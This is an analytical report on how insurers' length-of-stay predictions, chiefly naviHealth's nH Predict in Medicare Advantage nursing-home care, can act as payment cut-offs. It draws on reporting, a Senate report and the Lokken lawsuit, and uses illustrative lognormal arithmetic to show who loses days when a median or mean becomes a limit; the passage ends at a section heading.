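# Length-of-Stay Predictions as Cut-offs: Who Is Harmed by Central Estimates and What Calibrated Intervals Change

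## Predicting how long a patient will need care

In June 2019, Frances Walter, an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman, was in a nursing home recovering from a shattered shoulder, and an algorithm estimated that she would need to stay 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although medical notes from that month recorded that she could not dress or use the bathroom without help. More than a year later, a federal judge found that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of care, according to Ross and Herman (2023), who reported the case for the health news outlet STAT.

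A length-of-stay prediction is an estimate of how many days a patient will spend in a hospital or nursing home. Hospitals use these estimates to plan beds, nursing homes to schedule therapy, and insurers to forecast spending. Using the estimate as the date payment ends causes problems, because patients with similar records recover at very different speeds. This report covers what people who set or audit these dates should do about patients who need longer than predicted, and whether a range with a stated probability would serve better than a single figure. The main example is nursing-home care in Medicare Advantage, the privately run side of Medicare, which is the US public insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities.

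### From a patient's record to a number of days

A length-of-stay model starts from facts on file when the patient is admitted. In *Variation in skilled nursing facility practice patterns*, a white paper from the actuarial firm Milliman, Fitch, Broulette and colleagues (2024) tried age, sex, race, other illnesses, earlier hospital admissions, and the diagnosis group, length and intensive care days of the hospital stay that had just ended. Their model is a linear regression, which gives each input a weight and adds the weighted inputs to get an expected stay. They used it to compare nursing homes, so that a facility with sicker patients would not appear slow to discharge them.

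Walter's estimate came from nH Predict, a tool owned by naviHealth, which manages post-hospital care for insurers. According to Ross and Herman, the tool uses details such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar people in a database of 6 million patients, and its report gives an estimated length of stay and a target discharge date.

Both methods produce a single number. An ordinary regression estimates the average stay of patients with the same inputs. Matching produces a set of past stays, and the designer has to choose which single figure to report. If that figure describes the middle of the set, it is a central estimate. The decimal in 16.6 comes from the arithmetic and doesn't show how widely the similar patients' stays varied.

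A second gap is that the data contain recorded stays, meaning how long past patients stayed, while a reviewer wants to know the needed stay, meaning how long a patient requires care. A patient can stay after the need has passed or leave before it has, and payment rules encourage both.

### The middle, the tail and the range

A stay cannot be shorter than zero days, but nothing inherently limits its length until the benefit runs out. Setbacks also compound. An infection interrupts therapy, the days in bed weaken the patient, and that weakness slows the remaining therapy. When causes multiply like this instead of adding up, most stays are relatively short and a minority are much longer. The long stays form the right tail of the distribution, which is called right-skewed.

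The running example is an invented group of patients who are alike on everything the model uses. Their needed stays follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithms of the stays follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The median is 20 days and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.7, so a patient's needed stay is 20 × e^(0.7Z), where Z is a draw from a standard normal distribution. One standard deviation up or down roughly doubles or halves the stay, so about two thirds of the group need between 10 and 40 days. These numbers are illustrative and not fitted to data.

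The median is the duration that half the group does not exceed. The mean is the total number of days divided by the number of patients. In a lognormal distribution, long stays pull the mean above the median, here to 20 × e^(0.7²/2), or 25.6 days. If one patient in a hundred stays 100 days instead of 50, the mean rises by half a day and the median does not change.

A quantile, which generalizes the median, is the duration that a stated share of cases does not exceed. The 0.9 quantile corresponds to 1.28 on the bell curve, which gives 20 × e^(0.7 × 1.28) ≈ 49 days.

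| Figure | Days | Patients who need longer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 quantile | 8 | nine in ten |
| Median (0.5 quantile) | 20 | half |
| 0.75 quantile | 32 | one in four |
| 0.8 quantile | 36 | one in five |
| 0.9 quantile | 49 | one in ten |

A prediction interval is a range meant to contain one individual's actual duration with a stated probability. In the example, the interval from 8 to 49 days has a probability of 80 percent. An upper bound limits the duration on one side only. A patient from this group has a 90 percent probability of needing no more than 49 days. The coverage rate is the share of actual durations that lie inside their intervals, and a method is calibrated when that share equals the stated probability. The invented example is calibrated because its distribution is known exactly, but a real model is not guaranteed to be calibrated.

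Data on more patients reduces uncertainty about the median stay but doesn't narrow the prediction interval for an individual patient. With 6 million past patients, an analyst might know the median for Walter's kind of case to within a few hours but would still face a range of about six weeks for the next patient, because the spread comes from things that the inputs don't capture or that haven't happened yet. Better inputs would narrow the range somewhat.

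### Who pays for a nursing-home stay, and until when

A skilled nursing facility provides daily nursing or therapy that requires professional staff, usually for a few weeks after a hospital stay. Most are part of nursing homes that also house long-term residents, whose care Medicare does not pay for. *Skilled nursing facility services* (2026), by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, describes the rules for traditional Medicare. If a patient has spent at least three days as a hospital inpatient and needs daily skilled care, Medicare covers up to 100 days in a facility per spell of illness. It stops paying sooner if the patient no longer needs skilled care.

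Traditional Medicare also charges patients for long stays, but its schedule is public and the same for everyone. Patients pay no daily charge for the first 20 days. From day 21 to day 100 they pay a daily charge of $217 in 2026 and $222 in 2027, according to *2027 Medicare Parts A & B Premiums and Deductibles* (2026) from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the program. After day 100 they pay the full cost, as Medicare's patient guide, *Skilled nursing facility care*, explains. Someone at the 0.9 quantile of the running example would owe 29 daily charges, or $6,293 at the 2026 rate, unless other insurance or Medicaid covered it.

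Medicare Advantage replaces this arrangement with a private plan. Using CMS data, Freed, Fuglesten Biniek and colleagues (2026) count 35 million members, or 55 percent of eligible people, in *Medicare Advantage in 2026*. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) gives the same share for 2025, up from 37 percent in 2018. Plans may waive the three-day hospital requirement and may charge copayments during the first 20 days.

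Nursing facilities and Medicare Advantage plans have opposite financial incentives. Traditional Medicare pays the facility by the day, and MedPAC calculates that freestanding facilities made a margin of 24 percent on those payments in 2024, so an extra week is profitable. A Medicare Advantage plan receives a fixed monthly amount per member and saves money when the member leaves sooner. MedPAC's *Post-acute care* (2026) notes that payment by the day may encourage facilities to extend stays, and that plans' controls can eliminate unnecessary care or deny care that people need. An insurer can reasonably suspect that some long stays are longer than necessary, but that suspicion doesn't identify which ones.

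Plans control stays through utilization review, in which an insurer checks whether care is medically necessary and whether the plan will pay for it. In prior authorization, the facility or hospital requests approval before care begins, and the plan approves or refuses. During a stay, the plan reviews whether the patient still needs care. In practice the two overlap, because a plan can approve a stay in installments. Nursing-home representatives interviewed for MedPAC's *Estimated association between Medicare Advantage enrollment and hospitals' and post-acute care providers' finances* (2026) said some plans authorize 7 to 14 days at a time and require a new request for each extension. MedPAC did not choose its interviewees to be representative, so the interviews establish that the practice exists but not how common it is.

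A prediction made at admission can't take into account how the patient recovers. By day 20, the reviewer has almost three weeks of therapy notes, and the patients who recovered quickly have gone home. In the running example, half of the patients who still need care after day 20 will need it beyond day 32. A reviewer who still sees "20 days" on the screen is using an estimate for everyone admitted, including the patients who have already left.

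ConnectiCare's *Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage requirements*, an insurer's instructions to facilities, relays the CMS rule that patients in daily care must receive written notice at least two calendar days before the paid services end. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notifying enrollees of termination of provider services*, the plan stays liable until two days after the patient receives a valid notice. The Code's definition of termination includes payment that ends because a preauthorized course of treatment has run out, so a plan that approved 14 days must still give notice before they run out.

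After that, the patient can leave, or stay and run up a bill while appealing. Judith Sullivan, a 76-year-old in Connecticut whose case appears in KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care for Medicare Advantage Patients*, stayed another 18 days after major surgery and owed $10,406.36, or about $578 a day. She lost two appeals and then a hearing before an administrative law judge. Ken Drost, 87, stayed an extra week after hip surgery at a cost of $2,624, and his insurer agreed to pay just as the hearing on his third appeal was about to start. Two cases can't establish how often plans get it wrong, but they show that patients may have to cover the cost of their care while they appeal.

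### What the records show about typical stays

The official average was 30.7 days per admission in 2024, up from 26.1 in 2019, according to MedPAC. This figure is a mean, counts only days Medicare paid for, and applies only to traditional Medicare. Stays were shorter in Medicare Advantage in several of the comparisons MedPAC reviewed.

It is also an average of recorded stays, and the payment schedule affects how long those last. In 2023 claims, MedPAC found that 3.6 percent of stays ended on day 20, the last day without a charge, compared with 2.5 percent on day 19 and 2.6 percent on day 21. Recovery alone would not produce that peak. Some patients presumably left early to avoid the charge, and others may have stayed until day 20 because the days were free.

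Fitch and colleagues saw the same pattern in 627,095 traditional Medicare stays at 5,545 facilities. Discharges spiked at 20 days and again at 100, when the benefit runs out, with smaller spikes at 7, 14 and 28 days. They attribute the weekly spikes to facilities that reconsider the need for care only once a week, and think stays could be shorter. They also found large regional differences after adjusting for patients' characteristics. Stays averaged 20.7 days around Cambridge, Massachusetts, and 34.7 days in the Long Island suburbs of New York.

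Milliman sells advice on managing these stays, and the conclusion suits its clients. I wouldn't dismiss it for that reason alone, since a two-week gap between regions is hard to explain by patients' needs. But the inputs include no direct measure of whether the patient can walk or has someone at home to help, so some of what the paper treats as local habit could be need that doesn't appear in the claims files. For patients in the spike at 100 days, the record shows only that payment ended. They may have needed longer stays, a problem known as censoring.

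### A forecast and a limit

A central estimate is useful for some purposes. A plan that expects 1,000 patients like those in the running example should budget for 25,600 days, the mean times the number of patients. Long and short stays offset each other in the total, so the budget comes out about right. Using the median would leave it 5,600 days short. A family that hears "about three weeks" can start looking for a walk-in shower, and if recovery takes five weeks, they only have to do some rescheduling.

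A limit is the number of days after which payment or care stops for an individual patient, so short stays cannot offset long ones. Under a 20-day limit, the 12 days left unused by a patient who goes home on day 8 are not available to a patient who needs 32. If the limit is set at the median, half the group needs longer than the plan will pay for, even if the median is predicted perfectly. Evidence that a model predicts well on average therefore does not show that its predictions are suitable as limits.

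A predicted length of stay can change from a forecast to a limit without announcement. Its use depends on what happens by default when the predicted stay ends. If payment continues until a reviewer finds that this patient's need has ended, the prediction was a forecast. If payment stops unless the patient or the facility proves that the need continues, the prediction is being used as a limit, whatever its label in the software.

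A NaviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that nH Predict helps with discharge planning but does not make payment decisions, and that its length-of-stay figures "are estimates only." Whether that description is accurate depends on what the company's reviewers did when the predicted date arrived.

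## How one prediction tool was used: nH Predict

nH Predict is the best-documented case of a length-of-stay prediction used in payment reviews. Ross and Herman obtained internal naviHealth documents and interviewed former employees for four STAT stories in 2023, which the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reprints. Senate investigators later collected records from three insurers, and a class-action lawsuit has led the tool's owner to describe it in court filings.

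That owner is UnitedHealth Group, the parent of the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, UnitedHealthcare. It bought naviHealth in 2020 in a deal valued at $2.5 billion. naviHealth also works for Humana and several regional insurers, and by 2023 the plans it served had more than 15 million members. It originally offered to manage care for insurers' members for the first 60 to 90 days after hospital discharge and share any savings, so it had a financial interest in shorter stays. In 2022 Patrick Conway, who ran the UnitedHealth division that included naviHealth, reported with colleagues that the company saved more than 20 percent per episode of care on average. That figure doesn't show whether patients needed the care they no longer received.

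### What the tool produces

A naviHealth case manager, usually a nurse or therapist, runs nH Predict by entering a patient's main diagnosis and other illnesses, then answering questions from drop-down menus. Ross and Herman describe a session for a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease, diabetes and trouble swallowing. The questions covered how much trouble he had eating with a spoon, whether he could read and understand a newspaper, and how much help he needed to get to the toilet. Within minutes the software compared him with similar patients in its database of 6 million and estimated a stay of 17 days.

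The estimated stay is one of several outputs in a six-page report. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists the others: expected physical improvement, the help the patient will need after leaving, the risk of a return to hospital, the amount of therapy, and where similar patients went next. Staff ran the tool while a patient was still in hospital and again on arrival at the nursing home. Several former employees told Ross and Herman that the tool helped them understand a patient's condition and likely needs, but they objected to how managers applied it.

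To interpret "17 days," a reviewer would need facts that naviHealth has not published. Ross and Herman report that the projected stay is based on an average, which could be the mean or the median. In the running example, the mean is 25.6 days and the median is 20, so that choice alone moves the target date by almost six days. The company also hasn't published how much the similar patients' stays varied.

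The database is also largely undisclosed. naviHealth said it built the database over many years from providers' reports on patients' care and outcomes. It said the records include other Medicare Advantage members, their locations and their level of "social vulnerability," but declined to elaborate. If insurers had already ended payment early for many of those members, the estimate for a new patient would reflect those cut-offs. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies algorithmic bias, told STAT, "Length of stay is not some biological variable." It also depends on family support, the layout of the patient's home and what the patient can afford.

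One estimate in the STAT stories looks short even as an average. The tool allotted 20 days to a woman whose right side was paralyzed after a stroke, when the average for severely impaired stroke patients was almost double that. The tool may have matched her with people who had milder strokes, or with people whose own stays insurers had shortened. It may also have detected something about her that favored a fast recovery. Outsiders can't tell which without the data.

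When STAT reported on nH Predict, naviHealth had published no study of how the tool performed in practice and could not point to any peer-reviewed study that compared the tool's predicted discharge dates with patients' outcomes.

### The target for case managers

In 2022 naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping patients' nursing-home stays within 3 percent of the days nH Predict projected. For 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1 percent. Ross and Herman found the figures in confidential internal documents, including one manager's performance goals and a presentation to a larger group of employees.

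The company calculated the variance across all of a case manager's patients together. It subtracted the total days the tool had projected from the total days the patients stayed, then divided the difference by the projected total. One case manager whom STAT interviewed had 27 patients. If each had a projected stay of 17 days, or 459 days in total, the 1 percent target would leave fewer than five extra days for all 27 patients combined. The 3 percent target would have left almost 14.

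The 2023 document also counted "short stays," in which a patient quickly returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. A patient who went back to hospital on day 3 of a projected 17 would free 14 days for the manager's other patients. Even with those extra days, the target is hard to meet when needed stays have a long right tail. The managers in the presentation met it early in 2023 but were above it by the summer.

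Former employees said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even if the extra days were justified under Medicare's rules. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in the spring of 2023 for missing performance goals that included the length-of-stay target. She had also missed deadlines for filing paperwork, so it's unclear whether she would have been fired for missing the target alone. Others said that when employees repeatedly asked for extensions, managers questioned them and raised the possibility of retraining.

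naviHealth replied that it based the target on company-wide data, that it was one of several measures of performance, and that a miss only led supervisors to look more closely at the reasons. It said it did not apply the target to any individual patient's care. UnitedHealth called it false that naviHealth gives employees incentives to use a tool to deny care. The company is right that a total for 27 patients doesn't set a limit for any one of them. But a case manager can only lower the total by shortening somebody's stay, and the patients whose stays leave the most to cut are the ones who have run past their predicted dates.

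One training document addressed those patients. If a nurse argued that a patient was not safe to leave, it suggested replying that the projections rest on a "severity-adjusted" comparison with similar patients and asking, "Why would this patient be any different?" A spokesperson said the document was meant to draw out evidence from nursing homes. The statistical answer to the question is that, if the tool reports a median, half of any matched group will take longer than it predicts. The group's figure is no reason to think that a patient who is still unwell on the predicted date has recovered.

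The target also makes the tool difficult to validate afterwards. Once staff try to end stays near the projected date, recorded stays will be close to the projections even if the projections poorly estimated what patients needed.

### Four patients and their predicted dates

The table compares predicted and actual dates for four patients in Ross and Herman's stories, including Frances Walter, whose case opened the previous section.

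| Patient | Predicted stay | What the insurer did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frances Walter, 2019 | 16.6 days | Stopped payment on day 17 | A federal judge found that it owed her for over three weeks of care |
| Dolores Millam, 2020 | 15 days, to about August 18 | Sent notice a couple of days after August 18 | She went home in late October, and a judge ordered full payment |
| Unnamed patient in testimony from LeadingAge | 13.2 days | Did not pay for all the days of intravenous medicine | The prescription ran for another 16 days |
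| Gary Bent, 2022 | To July 4 | Began refusing payment on July 23 | He won two appeals, lost the third and was back in hospital a day after going home |

Walter's file contains the most direct evidence about what reviewers did. Two days before the insurer stopped paying, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate when asserting that Walter no longer met Medicare's criteria. The judge called the insurer's conclusion "at best, speculative."

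Millam's doctor had ordered her to keep weight off her broken leg for at least six weeks, but the tool predicted a 15-day stay. When the notice came, staff were moving her with a mechanical lift. She stayed for nearly three months, and her bill came to almost $40,000. UnitedHealthcare rejected her first appeal, and so did the outside contractor that reviews such disputes for Medicare, which found no medical reason for daily skilled care. The judge disagreed with both. Professionals who read the same records can reach different conclusions, which makes it harder to establish how many predictions were too short.

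The intravenous case comes from LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes and other providers, and its members benefit from longer stays. The claim is still easy to assess because CMS classes intravenous treatment as a skilled service and the prescription had a fixed end date. Casey Schwarz, a lawyer at the Medicare Rights Center, cautioned that judging whether such denials broke Medicare law requires all the details of the case.

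Bent's case best supports the company's description of the date as a guide. His doctors expected him to need eight weeks of rehabilitation after brain surgery. A naviHealth employee phoned his wife with the July 4 date before the nursing home's staff had evaluated him, but naviHealth then dropped that date and kept paying until late July. Its third refusal to keep paying stood, and he went home with a fever. The next morning his family could not wake him, and doctors treated him in hospital for bacterial meningitis for three weeks.

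Reporters, lawyers and a trade group found these patients because something had gone wrong. The cases show how a predicted date can be used in a decision, but not how often an accurate prediction got someone home sooner without harm.

### UnitedHealth's account

The company's fullest public description of the process is its February 2026 brief, which it filed to resist demands for more documents. Its facts come from written declarations by Allysia Druga and Andrea Vogler. About 2,300 clinicians work for naviHealth, according to UnitedHealth Group. About 2,000 of them are care coordinators, the company's name for case managers, and 1,500 of those follow patients who are already in a facility. About 122 are physicians with the title of medical director.

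A coordinator may approve more days but may not refuse them. When a coordinator can't determine whether care is still medically necessary, the case goes to a medical director, who reviews the patient's clinical information against Medicare's criteria. These include a daily need for skilled nursing or rehabilitation that, as a practical matter, only a nursing facility can meet. New medical directors train for 8 to 12 weeks. UnitedHealth adds that Congress expected private plans to control costs and that CMS accepts utilization review as a way to reduce inappropriate care.

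The company says that only medical directors refuse payment, and that they do so without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to plan a patient's discharge, for instance by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment. They also use it to help schedule the next medical-necessity review, although each coordinator is responsible for the schedule and can choose a different date on clinical grounds. Coordinators stopped using the tool in prior authorization in May 2023, and naviHealth doesn't use it for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, which treat patients with more complex needs.

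UnitedHealth writes that medical directors have "never relied" on the tool to deny care in prior authorization. The equivalent statement about stays already under way is in the present tense, so it doesn't directly contradict the 2019 record in which a medical director cited Walter's estimate. No judge or jury has yet tested either declaration.

Ross and Herman's sources also said that physicians made the final decision, and that case managers gathered the records, ran the tool and chose whether to press for more days. But they disputed how carefully the physicians reviewed the cases. In 2021, employees in at least two states complained that physicians were ending payment for patients whom coordinators had marked as not ready to leave, including two who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor answered complaints about one physician by telling staff that the reviewer "isn't necessarily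 reading and looking at everything we're doing." A senior clinical manager told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and trains its physicians to read every document in a case.

### How a review date can change the outcome

Even if UnitedHealth's account is entirely correct, the tool can affect how many nursing-home days a patient gets, because payment can end at a review. A patient whose review is tomorrow could lose payment for the bed almost two weeks earlier than one whose next review is two weeks away.

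The effect is largest for people with long recoveries, because they go through the most reviews. Suppose that reviewers mistakenly find that the need for care has ended one time in ten, and that reviews start on day 20, the median in the running example, and recur every week. A patient who needs 18 days of care has no reviews, while one who needs 45 days has reviews on days 20, 27, 34 and 41, and the chance that at least one of them goes wrong is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent. If the first review were on day 34, the chance would be 19 percent. The second patient would also lose more care from an earlier mistake, 25 days if it came on day 20 and four if it came on day 41.

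These numbers are invented, but naviHealth did repeat its reviews. One former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that the review could restart. The company said repeated refusals can happen because an obstacle to discharge, such as a missing wheelchair ramp, has since been fixed, or because the company disagrees with the contractor that decided the appeal.

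Staff also plan around the predicted date. A naviHealth training document directed case managers to raise the tentative discharge date at the first visit, so that a refusal would not come as a surprise, and to discuss it again 24 to 48 hours before issuing one. This schedule makes discharge on that date the default, and the nursing home has to justify any longer stay. CMS told STAT in 2023 that a plan may use software to predict a stay but may not end payment on the prediction alone. A plan can comply with that rule on paper, with a physician signing every refusal, while its refusals still cluster on the predicted date.

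One reasonable defense of using the tool to set review dates is that reviews have to happen on some date, and a date based on similar patients' stays is probably better than reviewing everyone on day 20. If the reviewers were accurate, reviews on a well-chosen date would cut only days that patients did not need. The harm depends on how often reviewers are wrong and whether the projected date influences them.

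An auditor could investigate that influence by comparing each patient's predicted discharge date with the date on the notice that ended payment, and by checking how often physicians overruled coordinators who had asked for more time. Nobody has published such a comparison. UnitedHealth has agreed to give the plaintiffs the number of notices it issued and has agreed or offered to provide a sample of patients' administrative records.

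### What the Senate's denial rates can show

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, uses more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS to calculate how often each insurer refused care after a hospital stay. UnitedHealthcare initially refused 10.9 percent of requests for this care in 2020, 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Its refusal rate for all types of care barely changed, from 7.3 percent in 2019 to 7.6 percent in 2022. Critics of nH Predict often cite the rise in refusals of post-hospital care, but the figures can't show how much of it, if any, the tool caused.

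They cover refusals of prior authorization, which mostly concern whether a patient could enter a facility, whereas nH Predict's length-of-stay estimate concerns when a patient should leave. The tool may also have been used in admission decisions for a time. A January 2022 presentation described coordinators completing nH Predict during the hospital stay to determine the best placement, and two employees told STAT that naviHealth used the tool to screen admission requests until the summer of 2023. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong to the extent that it suggested the tool made those decisions.

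The breakdown by facility, from the report's appendix, is more difficult to reconcile with an explanation based on the tool.

| Year | All three types | Skilled nursing facilities | Rehabilitation hospitals | Long-term acute care hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8.7% | 1.4% | 43.6% | 53.7% |
| 2020 | 10.9% | 4.1% | 41.8% | 50.9% |
| 2021 | 16.3% | 7.3% | 55.4% | 69.2% |
| 2022 | 22.7% | 12.6% | 71.4% | 83.7% |

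Refusals rose ninefold in three years for skilled nursing facilities, by far the largest proportional increase. But they also rose steeply for the two kinds of hospital where the company says it doesn't use nH Predict. The request counts imply about 74,500 refusals in 2022, 54 percent of them for those hospitals. naviHealth reviews requests for all three types of facility, so the pattern fits a general tightening of its reviews at least as well as an effect of the software.

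UnitedHealthcare was also introducing other technology in these years. In 2021 a company committee considered a separate model for approving requests automatically, after initial tests had produced faster reviews and more refusals. According to the committee's minutes, the extra refusals came from evidence that the original reviewers had missed. Humana had used naviHealth since 2017, and its refusal rate for skilled nursing facilities fell from 7.1 percent in 2019 to 6.3 percent in 2022. CVS's rate stayed between 18 and 20 percent throughout, well above UnitedHealthcare's even in 2022. If using naviHealth had been enough to raise refusals, Humana's rate would probably have risen too.

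It is also unclear when naviHealth began managing these requests for UnitedHealthcare. The Senate staff call 2022 the first full year in which it did so, while UnitedHealth Group writes that naviHealth began some of this work in July 2019. The report does establish that UnitedHealthcare refused far more requests than before, and that the public totals did not show the increase.

### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*

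The main lawsuit over the tool began in federal court in Minnesota on November 14, 2023. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone in UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans who lost benefits because of nH Predict since November 2019. The widely repeated "90% error rate" comes from their complaint. It is the share of challenged refusals that were reversed, not a measure of the tool's accuracy.

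In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing survived. Both are based on the Evidence of Coverage, which sets out a plan's terms for its members. In it, UnitedHealthcare stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. The outcome will therefore depend on whether the company kept that promise. The case is not designed to settle whether any patient needed more days or whether the predictions were accurate.

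The two sides then fought over documents. On March 9, 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over material on how nH Predict works, what its developers intended, what savings the company expected, and whether anyone designed it to replace physicians' decisions (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). She also ordered it to produce its internal AI Review Board's records on nH Predict, and the performance evaluations, pay records and disciplinary records, going back to November 2017, of care coordinators and of the medical directors who make recommendations on this kind of care. Those personnel files could settle much of the dispute over the 1 percent target.

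Elkins let UnitedHealth withhold the tool's data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it, because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to a contract claim. That ruling is sensible for a case about who made the decisions, but it means the lawsuit may never reveal the spread of stays behind each estimate. The documents on how the tool works could still show whether it reports a mean or a median. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, UnitedHealth got an extra month to comply after citing the volume of data and records going back nearly nine years.

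In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to ask the court to certify the class, which would let them sue on behalf of all affected members. It scheduled fact-finding to end in March 2027 and the case to be ready for trial by about December 6, 2027.

In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), the company asked in August to add a defense under the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents courts from awarding damages that would amount to changing a price filed with a regulator. The doctrine matters here because the plaintiffs calculate their losses from the price of the plans. In the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), they argue that members overpaid for plans that promised a review by clinicians and used nH Predict instead.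 Elkins allowed the defense on September 1, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). She also moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to October 14 and told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps, so the December and 2027 dates may slip. No court has yet decided whether nH Predict replaced physicians' judgment.

UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed three days after the September ruling, lists eight plaintiffs, five of whom are estates or their representatives. One of the five is the estate of William Hull, who was a plaintiff in his own name until this summer.

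Humana faces a parallel class action over its use of naviHealth. Ross and Herman describe the case of Susan Hagood, whose family is part of the suit. Humana stopped paying for her nursing-home care after two weeks, when she was 80 and still incapacitated following sepsis. An administrative law judge rejected the family's appeal. Humana said it uses "augmented intelligence" to speed up and approve requests, and that only physicians refuse them.

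## Who is cut short when the median or mean becomes the limit

The lawsuit may never show how accurate nH Predict is, but a limit at the median would cut care short for half the group even if the tool predicted the median perfectly. How many days those patients lose, and who loses the most, depends on how widely needed stays vary. The arithmetic below applies to any prediction used as a limit. UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict that way.

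### Counting the unmet days

Let T be the number of days a patient needs to stay and L the limit. The patient's unmet days are max(T − L, 0), which is zero for anyone who recovers within the limit. The expected number of unmet days, E[max(T − L, 0)], is the average over everyone admitted, including patients with no unmet days.

One way to calculate it is to go through the days after the limit and take the share of patients who still need care on each. In the running example, 28 percent still need care after day 30, 16 percent after day 40, 6 percent after day 60 and 1 percent after day 100. Adding up these shares for every day past the limit gives the expected unmet days:

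E[max(T − L, 0)] = ∫ P(T > t) dt, from t = L to infinity

For a lognormal distribution with median m, mean μ and log standard deviation σ, the sum has an exact solution:

E[max(T − L, 0)] = μ × Φ((ln(m/L) + σ²)/σ) − L × Φ(ln(m/L)/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The μ term is the total number of days needed by patients who exceed the limit, averaged over everyone admitted. The L term subtracts the days the insurer paid for those patients. With the limit at the median, ln(m/L) is zero, so the formula gives 25.6 × Φ(0.7) − 20 × 0.5 = 19.4 − 10 = 9.4 days.

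| Limit | Days | Overruns | Unmet days per admission | Unmet days per overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 20 | 50% | 9.4 | 18.7 |
| Mean | 25.6 | 36% | 7.0 | 19.3 |
| 0.9 quantile | 49 | 10% | 2.3 | 22.6 |

Patients in this group need 25.6 days on average. An insurer that stops paying at the median, day 20, covers an average of 16 days per admission, which leaves about 37 percent of the days these patients need unpaid.

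Fewer than half of the patients need to stay longer than the mean, because it lies above the median. Raising the limit from the median to the mean spares the patients who needed only a few more days. The patients still cut short have longer recoveries, so the average loss among them rises with the limit.

The losses are also very uneven. Under a 20-day limit, the quarter of patients who need between 20 and 32 days go without an average of about five days each. The tenth with the longest needs go without an average of about 52 days each and account for 55 percent of all unmet days. An audit that reports only the share of patients cut short would not show this difference.

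These figures assume that the tool reports the true median, which it won't if its database includes stays that insurers had already shortened. If the reported median were 15 days instead of 20, 66 percent of patients would need more days than the limit allows, and average unmet days per admission would rise from 9.4 to 12.3.

### What a better prediction could change

In July 1982 the evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould learned that he had abdominal mesothelioma, a rare cancer, and read that median survival was eight months after diagnosis. *The Median Isn't the Message* (Gould, 1985) explains why he didn't treat this figure as a forecast of his own death. He reasoned that survival times had to be right-skewed, with a few patients living for years, and that his chances of outliving the median were very good because he was young, his doctors had caught the disease fairly early and he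 would get excellent treatment. He lived for another 20 years and died of a different cancer, according to The Society Pages, a sociology site, but his reasoning would have been just as sound if he had died within the year.

Gould's age and the stage of his disease were known at diagnosis, so a model could have used them to give him a longer estimate. Similar facts are available for a nursing-home patient on the day of admission, such as whether she could walk before her fall, whether her bedroom is upstairs, and whether anyone at home can help her wash. A tool that leaves them out will group together patients with quite different prospects whom a better tool could separate.

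Other variation comes from events after admission. Amber Lynch, the former naviHealth case manager, complained to Ross and Herman that the length-of-stay target made no allowance for patients who caught pneumonia or Covid. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center in Seattle, told them, "We cannot know at the admission what will happen later." No model can remove this variation on day one, but one that updates during the stay can adjust its prediction once an infection appears.

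Suppose better inputs made the model in the running example more accurate, cutting the log standard deviation from 0.7 to 0.35. Halving the standard deviation cuts the variance to a quarter, so the new inputs would have to explain three quarters of the variance that the current inputs leave unexplained. That would be a very large improvement, and naviHealth hasn't published the figures outsiders would need to judge whether it is possible. The better model would give some patients longer estimates and others shorter ones. The next table covers a subgroup whose median is still 20 days.

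| Limit | Days | Overruns | Unmet days per admission | Unmet days per overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 20 | 50% | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Mean | 21.3 | 43% | 3.0 | 6.9 |
| 0.9 quantile | 31 | 10% | 0.6 | 6.1 |

With the median as the limit, the better model reduces unmet days by almost two thirds but still cuts half of patients short. With the mean as the limit, the share of patients cut short rises from 36 to 43 percent, because a narrower distribution is less skewed and its mean is closer to its median.

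A more accurate model helps an insurer most when the insurer sets its limit high in the distribution. At the 0.9 quantile, the better model lets the insurer set the limit at day 31 instead of day 49 while still cutting short only one patient in ten. So an insurer that wants shorter stays has a good reason to invest in prediction, as long as it doesn't then set the limit at the median.

### Right for a budget, wrong for a person

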